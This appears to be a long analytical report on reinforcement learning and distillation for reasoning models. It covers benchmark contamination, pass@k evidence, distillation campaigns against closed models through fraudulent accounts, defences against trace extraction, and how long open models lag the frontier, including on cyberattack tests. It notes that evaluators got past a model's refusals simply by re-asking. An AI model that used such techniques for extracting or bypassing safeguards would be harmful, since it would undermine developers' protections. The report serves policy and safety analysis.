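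*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen models had memorized benchmark questions. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. In one example, which showed a smaller share of the question than usual, the prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A general Qwen model supplied both the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and the correct answer, 7. On a test released in May 2025, after the model came out, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. It completed 20% of the AIME questions from 2024 and none from 2025.

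This is contamination, which means that test questions were in the training data. To test whether it explains the random-reward result, the group generated new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions and squares. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on them, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The group takes this as proof that the earlier gains came from memory. It is good evidence that real learning needs correct rewards. But the new problems, unlike MATH-500, are pure calculation, and writing code that never runs would probably help much less with them. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly show whether the earlier gains came from memory or from the habit of writing such code.

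Others have attacked both explanations:

- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, compare their results with a starting score that is too low. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*.) That paper's rerun put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points above Shao's figure. From there, correct rewards would add about 14 points and random ones 6 or 7. Qwen's base models do badly when the tester uses the official chat format, so some of the apparent learning was probably just getting used to it.
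- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets are among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. A list of named sources can't rule out copies elsewhere in web text, though.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

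Habit and memory probably both contribute, and either one makes a MATH-500 or AIME 2024 gain on a Qwen model weak evidence of better reasoning. Nearly all the cheap reinforcement learning projects started from Qwen, directly or through DeepSeek's distilled models. The AIME 2025 results are more trustworthy because the questions are newer than the training data of the models in these experiments. Random and wrong rewards changed those scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, while DeepScaleR and the distilled models kept large gains. DeepSeek also got high scores by distilling R1 into Llama models. The AIME 2025 check gets weaker with time, because a model trained in 2026 may well have the 2025 exam in its training data. VibeThinker-3B's 91.4% on that exam therefore deserves more caution than the same score would have in early 2025.

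### Reliability and new problems

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem at each attempt (its pass@1). Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64) is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 80%, pass@64 only rises from 96% to practically 100%. The model is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training. Comparing pass@k before and after training, with a large k, is therefore a way to look for new abilities.

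In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small k, sometimes by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

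The group concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The narrowing makes sense because training moves probability towards the kinds of solution that earned rewards, so a rare approach that works on a few other problems may become even rarer.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this method. A program guessing random numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 64% chance of answering an AIME question correctly within 1,024 attempts. Base models give more varied answers than trained ones, so guessing may help them more. The group checked for this by reading the solutions to hard problems. The base model had solved seven AIME 2024 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for five of the six clear cases it had written at least one sound solution. The numbers are small, but the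 programming results support the same conclusion, and a guess will rarely pass a full set of software tests.

Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student beat its base model at every k the group tried, which suggests that R1's traces had taught it to solve new problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results fit this, though they tested only up to k = 10. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points at pass@1 to 0.2 at pass@10, while the lead of a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the s1 project's traces grew from 5.7 to 13.5.

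#### The ProRL dispute

ProRL, an Nvidia project, was the main counterexample. It trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model with reinforcement learning for a long time, using changes to GRPO that keep the model trying different approaches. Its developers argued that Yue's pattern appears in fields where the base model has already been trained thoroughly, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend a model's abilities elsewhere.

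Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested ProRL's models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did, and failed on 175 that its starting model could solve. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would have expected, but so were most of the losses. Some gains and losses will occur by chance, because a model that solves a question only once in several thousand attempts will solve it in some tests and not in others. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain more than three losses for every gain.

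Results vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, a huge practical gain, but both the original and trained models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt, against 4% for the original, but after 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, against 40% for the original. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead through the largest number of attempts, so training did expand the range of problems it could solve in some cases. *The Invisible Leash* also compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset. Reinforcement learning caused a net loss of solvable problems on four of six tests, while supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any of them.

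Later work suggests that a model can gain some new abilities even when its total pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly hid this gain in the total. The losses came mainly from continuing to train on problems the model already solved often. Restricting training to problems the model had failed in all eight of eight attempts raised total pass@256 above the base model's.

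Small tests are a problem in this debate too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from an experiment on a Qwen3 model that reinforcement learning enables models to solve essentially no new problems. Its evidence is a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one question if the test had 30.

### When reinforcement learning does add something

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to prove that an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own tiny models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems. They could set the number of arithmetic operations in each problem, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which removes most lucky guesses.

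Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the group trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost no success. Training on problems far beyond the base model's range didn't work because the model earned too few rewards. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about their own experiments, since pretraining covers competition maths well but not the puzzles in some of the opposing studies.

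A second experiment varied how often simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in pretraining. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant data, reinforcement learning could not carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1%, it could, even for the hardest problems. The group also tried mid-training, an extra stage of ordinary text prediction on material close to the target problems. Combining it with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, using the same amount of computation. These results come from very small models and artificial text, so the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to real systems.

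Other controlled studies also found that new abilities depend on having something to build on. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills if it had already learned each one separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the base model never solved in many attempts. A right-or-wrong reward failed, as expected from GRPO's formula. When the reward first gave credit for partial progress, the model improved little for a long time, then suddenly learned to solve the problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) got a similar result by mixing in easier versions of the task.

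None of this shows that the cheap projects created new abilities. They mostly used simple rewards and short runs to train on competition maths, which their starting models already knew well. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. Extending a model's abilities would take more care but not necessarily much more money, since the main requirement in these experiments was a set of problems or rewards at the right level of difficulty. Distillation already adds abilities cheaply if a stronger teacher model is available.

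### What a test of the base model can miss

If an ability was already in the base model, strong elicitation could have revealed it before any reasoning training. When a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will usually conclude that the model can't do it. With 64 attempts and a reliable way to check them, the tester would almost certainly find that it can. In principle, the base model's developer could have anticipated much of what cheap reinforcement learning later brought out.

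In practice, there is a limit to how low a success rate repeated attempts can detect. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true chance of success could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Reinforcement learning can work with a chance that low, because a training run may make millions of attempts at related problems and reinforces each success. A tester would need far more than 128 attempts to detect abilities this rare, and for many dangerous tasks an expert must judge each attempt.

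Greater reliability can also be dangerous in itself. A person who can check results automatically, for instance by running attack software, can get by with a 5% success rate, but someone following laboratory instructions can't try 64 versions and may not recognise the right one. Reliability matters more in long tasks, where training that adds no new skill at any single step can still make the whole task possible. If a task takes ten steps and none can be checked or repeated, a model with a 5% success rate per step will practically never finish it, while one with an 80% rate will finish about 11% of the time.

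If the training itself creates the ability, a test of the base model can miss it completely. This is most likely with distillation, where the student gets knowledge or methods from the teacher's traces that no amount of sampling would have revealed beforehand. Whether a base model's safety result still holds would then depend on which teachers become available after its release, which its developer can't control.

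## Large-scale copying from closed models

The strongest potential teachers are mostly closed models, which customers can use over the internet but can't download. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. In 2026 the two companies and the US government accused several Chinese developers of doing so anyway, with far more data than any of the distillation projects described so far. A developer that copies a model this way gains abilities it did not pay to develop, probably without the original model's safeguards.

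### What hiding the traces protects

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning traces since o1, and Anthropic hides Claude's. Customers see the final answer, any actions the model takes with tools, and often a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, explains that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model.

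For the earlier problem about the sum of square roots, whose answer was 12, a summary of the trace might read, "Found a formula for Sₙ, then factored 289 to get n = 12." A student trained on this summary learns which method worked. But the summary leaves out where the teacher flags its formula as possibly wrong and rechecks the steps, and where it substitutes 12 back in at the end. It also omits any approaches the teacher tried and dropped, which probably help a student learn when to give up on one.

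But hiding the reasoning traces leaves much of a model's work visible. When a model works on a long programming task, its output includes its commands and edits, which a student model can imitate without seeing the reasoning behind them. Developers can also use a closed model to train a rival without getting worked solutions from it, and hiding the traces doesn't prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as the scorer for reinforcement learning. Other distillers use closed models to write tens of thousands of new training tasks.

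Reinforcement learning can also make up for missing traces, because a student that solves some problems can find its own intermediate steps, as R1-Zero did. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small students trained on the visible summaries of closed models did about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on the full traces. The largest students had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to copy the most capable closed models, so the result may not hold for a serious competitor.

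### OpenAI's transfer study

OpenAI studied the same question for cyber skills. It trained two students, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer would normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact traces. OpenAI compared the students on cyber tests after SFT, then trained both further with reinforcement learning and compared them again.

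After SFT, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the student that had seen only summaries. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it was ahead only with the largest inference budget tested, the limit on computation while answering. With smaller budgets, the student that had seen only summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports more simply that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

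One possible reason is that exact traces train a student model to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish. Summaries may train a more compact style that works better when tokens are limited. DeepScaleR's starting model seems to have had the same problem with a short context window.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit how much cyberattack ability a student picks up. That is reasonable, because a well-funded attacker would probably pay for the largest budget, where the traces still helped. But the study measured only what the exact traces added. The other student also learned from the teacher, and hiding the traces would not prevent that part of the transfer. OpenAI ran the study internally and has a commercial reason to protect its traces, though a company trying only to make a case would be unlikely to choose such a mixed result.

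Anthropic makes a broader claim in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says it found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. This is more plausible for cyber than for biology, because writing attack software draws heavily on general programming, which is among the skills distillers most want. A student model can't learn biological facts from training examples that never mention them, although better general reasoning may help it use facts it already knows from pretraining.

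### The companies' figures

OpenAI gave no details of its evidence when it first accused DeepSeek of copying its work after R1's release, as Sherry reported in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic published the first detailed figures. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

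Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including a much larger one by Alibaba. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the report's figure for DeepSeek. OpenAI then reported in the autumn on a July campaign, which Tom's Hardware covers in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

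| Developer accused | Accuser and date | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 12 million distillation attempts in 14 days in July |
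| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | Almost 300,000 customer requests relayed in ten days |
| People linked to Moonshot, and others | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and Anthropic believes Alibaba used them to train three generations of Qwen. MiniMax reacted fastest to changes at Anthropic. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

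Anthropic reports that these campaigns sometimes recovered hidden traces too, though most attempts failed. OpenAI describes the 16,000 requests in the July campaign as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", and it isn't sure that a single group was behind them. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports related activity by more than 15,000 users, but OpenAI links only a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot. In November OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over unauthorised distillation.

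All these figures come from the companies themselves, and both compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic also supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February account, it argues that copying explains a significant part of the Chinese progress that others take as proof that the restrictions have failed. The US government takes the companies' side. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

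It is also hard to tell from the totals how much training data the companies obtained. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for R1's distilled models. But one programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and developers discard many of the results. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research help, such as developing its training infrastructure. Small totals can still have large effects. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would be enough for a dataset larger than OpenThoughts', and the 16,000 requests that OpenAI reported are about as many as the examples in Bespoke-Stratos. The rise in DeepSeek's total between February and September may partly reflect better detection.

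Reuters found more independent evidence in documents written by Chinese organisations. It reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results in November 2026 (carried by the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and improve training material in languages other than Chinese.

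The review shows that training on American models' outputs is common in China and that researchers often do it openly. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation for industry but doesn't tell companies to distil American models in particular. However, the Reuters examples mostly involve smaller models and modest datasets, so they do not confirm the covert campaigns of millions of exchanges that Anthropic describes.

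### How much copying matters

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag behind the best American models could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. The article puts that lag at three to six months, so on those figures copying saves Chinese developers slightly less than that. This would matter a great deal commercially, but ending copying completely would delay the spread of a new capability by months rather than years.

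Khan's figure is one expert's estimate of how Chinese developers would have done without outputs from American models, which nobody can observe. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it is one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. R1-Zero gives their view some support, since it learned to reason without a teacher model's reasoning traces.

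The Hindustan Times also points to China's supply of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a researcher of Chinese origin may well work outside China.

ByteDance's experience is more informative. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leaders and would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm, and ByteDance has plenty of money and engineers, so his admission suggests that distillation gives its rivals a real advantage, though it doesn't show how large.

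Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes Zhang's argument further. He told Semafor that distillation is a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, because "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". Microsoft advertises its own models as built with "zero distillation", so he too has a commercial interest in this argument. DeepSeek's distilled models support part of his view, since none of them matched R1. But a developer can follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as DeepScaleR's developers did.

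Whether a copied model can overtake its teacher matters less for safety, because if a frontier model can give serious help with cyberattacks, a slightly worse copy may be able to as well.

#### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Within a week, the US government accused the company of building K3 by secretly copying Anthropic's model and of using banned Nvidia chips, as the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) records. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

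OpenAI's later account does little to settle the matter. Its high-volume days, 24 and 25 July, came more than a week after K3's release, so data collected then can't have helped train the released version. The activity had begun on 1 July, but at a low volume. Anthropic's February figure is more relevant, because the 3.4 million exchanges collected by then could have been used to train K3, but it isn't clear which exchanges Moonshot used or how much they helped.

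In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for signs of copying in the model itself. They had obtained hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had six open-weight models, including K3, solve 90 problems, 12 from AIME and 78 from programming contests. They gave each model the first four words of a closed model's trace and checked how closely the rest of its reasoning resembled the closed model's. To tell whether the opening words themselves changed a model's style, they also had the models reason with no opening words, with an opening from their own traces, and with one from the older Kimi K2.5.

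The Indian Express reports that K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden traces of both closed models for certain prompts. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. So not all reasoning models share this resemblance, and text resembling those traces may well have reached K3's training data. The researchers write that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have learned the style indirectly, from public text or from another model that had learned from Claude. A shared style is also weak evidence of how much of K3's ability came from copying. Together with Anthropic's reports, the study makes Moonshot's denial less credible but doesn't disprove it.

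### Countermeasures

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to stop distillers at several points. They use classifiers, smaller models that screen for suspicious requests and for reasoning about to leak into an answer. OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning traces. Since a single request often looks innocent, investigators search for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical questions about one narrow skill, and close whole networks at once. Both companies share their findings with other developers.

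These defences seem to have helped a great deal, at least for now. In OpenAI's internal test with automated attackers, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation.

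Against campaigns this large, even a small failure rate in the defences matters. If 0.2% of 3 million requests a day succeeded, a distiller would get 6,000 traces daily, about seven times as many as in LIMO's dataset. Cutting 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99% would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million. A developer would hope to close the accounts long before a campaign reached that size. But OpenAI tested its defences against attacks it could think of, and distillers have repeatedly come up with new ones. Anthropic says its measures may not work for long.

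Another approach is to make the outputs less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher model chooses tokens so that its traces still lead to correct answers but train a student poorly. In a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, one of its developers gives an example in which the teacher scored 80% and the method reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the altered text looked normal, but it included oddities such as fragments of computer code in a school problem about money, which ordinary customers would also have to read. The speaker expected that someone could find a way round the method, and a distiller could presumably filter out such oddities.

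*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to be enough, because the incentive to distil would remain even if distillation became much more expensive or produced much worse models. A rough calculation shows why. At the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable model, $50 per million output tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for R1's distilled models would cost about $215,000, and countermeasures that made them ten times as expensive would raise that to only about $2 million. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, and American developers spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to it, according to the Hindustan Times.

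*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, applies the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities in general. An actor weighs a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. After a developer first demonstrates a capability, better hardware and algorithms usually make it cheaper to reproduce, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. A defence that adds a fixed cost therefore keeps fewer of them out over time.

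RAND suggests that broader policy tools may be needed, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, agrees that companies can't sufficiently deter distillation by themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against companies that carry out covert, large-scale distillation. Existing law offers limited help. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) notes that the American companies treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, which are contractual violations. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that trade-secret law probably doesn't cover mass distillation, because the distiller receives the same kind of output as any customer. It adds that obtaining full hidden traces would be a different matter. LawAI said there was no evidence of this, but Anthropic's September report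 has since made that statement out of date.

A broad ban on distillation would also affect many people who have done nothing covert. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute for AI trains its Olmo models on outputs from both open and closed models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that restricting distillation would put the United States at a disadvantage. Rules aimed at fraudulent accounts would avoid most of these problems but would be hard to enforce against foreign companies.

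Closed developers can also limit who can use a model. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access to its main product would cost a developer more than 5 to 7% of revenue, and the protection ends when the developer releases a similarly capable model to the public.

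## How long frontier capabilities take to reach other developers

Other developers catch up with the best closed models partly by copying them and partly through their own work. Capability lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of ability and another class of models, usually open-weight ones, reaching the same level by any means.

To measure it, an evaluator gives many models the same test, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and subtracts the release dates. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

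gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

The lag of 3.4 months describes past releases. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, and the lag does not establish when an open model will reach that score. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release, although its developer may have had the model for some time before that.

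Open models used to take longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that they took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. R1 followed o1-preview by only four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months.

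### Why general estimates range from three months to eight

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier on this index by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. So when the scores are uncertain, the open model gets the benefit of the doubt. The uncertainty is large. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.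 That range includes the 158.2 of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. (Epoch AI compares two models within the same resample, which is a stricter test than checking whether their ranges overlap.)

The four-month lag would become six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months.

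The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an even longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had performed level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI used a statistical method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d is

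p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The individual scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters. CTF-Archive-Diamond tests models on hacking puzzles, PortBench on rewriting a program in another language, and ARC-AGI-2 on abstract reasoning.

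| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mostly not | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the maths test but 16 points lower on PortBench. An evaluator who used only the maths test would find that V4 Pro had overtaken Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months earlier.

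One likely reason is overfitting to well-known public tests. Epoch AI considers this a plausible explanation for why open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its own figure may therefore be too low. But overfitting may not be the only reason, since V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, whose questions are public. The older public tests are also now too easy to show a lag of several months.

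CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four differ partly because of their methods. CAISI included private tests and matched V4 Pro to a model of similar estimated ability, while Epoch AI relied more on public tests and resolved uncertainty in favor of open models. With stricter matching, Epoch AI's estimate is two months shorter than CAISI's.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and objects that CAISI's chart shows Chinese models falling further behind while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant gap. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so there is no good reason to dismiss its eight-month estimate. Its claim that the gap is widening is weaker. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that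 model's overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

### Cyberattack skills

The most detailed lag measurements for a dangerous capability are in cyber. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for open models released from January to September 2025.

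AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, and eight normally need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. AISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, uses AISI's chart to place V4 Pro lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was released more than eight months before V4 Pro.

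AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best cyber model even when new. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore more than seven months, so the top of AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 but not V4 Pro.

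AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the true lags may be slightly shorter. V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again, so safeguards hardly mattered.

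The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly offsets a lower success rate.

#### Kimi K3

AISI cautioned against using its figures to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in cyber capabilities in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided the first evidence on this question on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

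The two institutes used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, from crashing the program to running code the attacker chooses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores.

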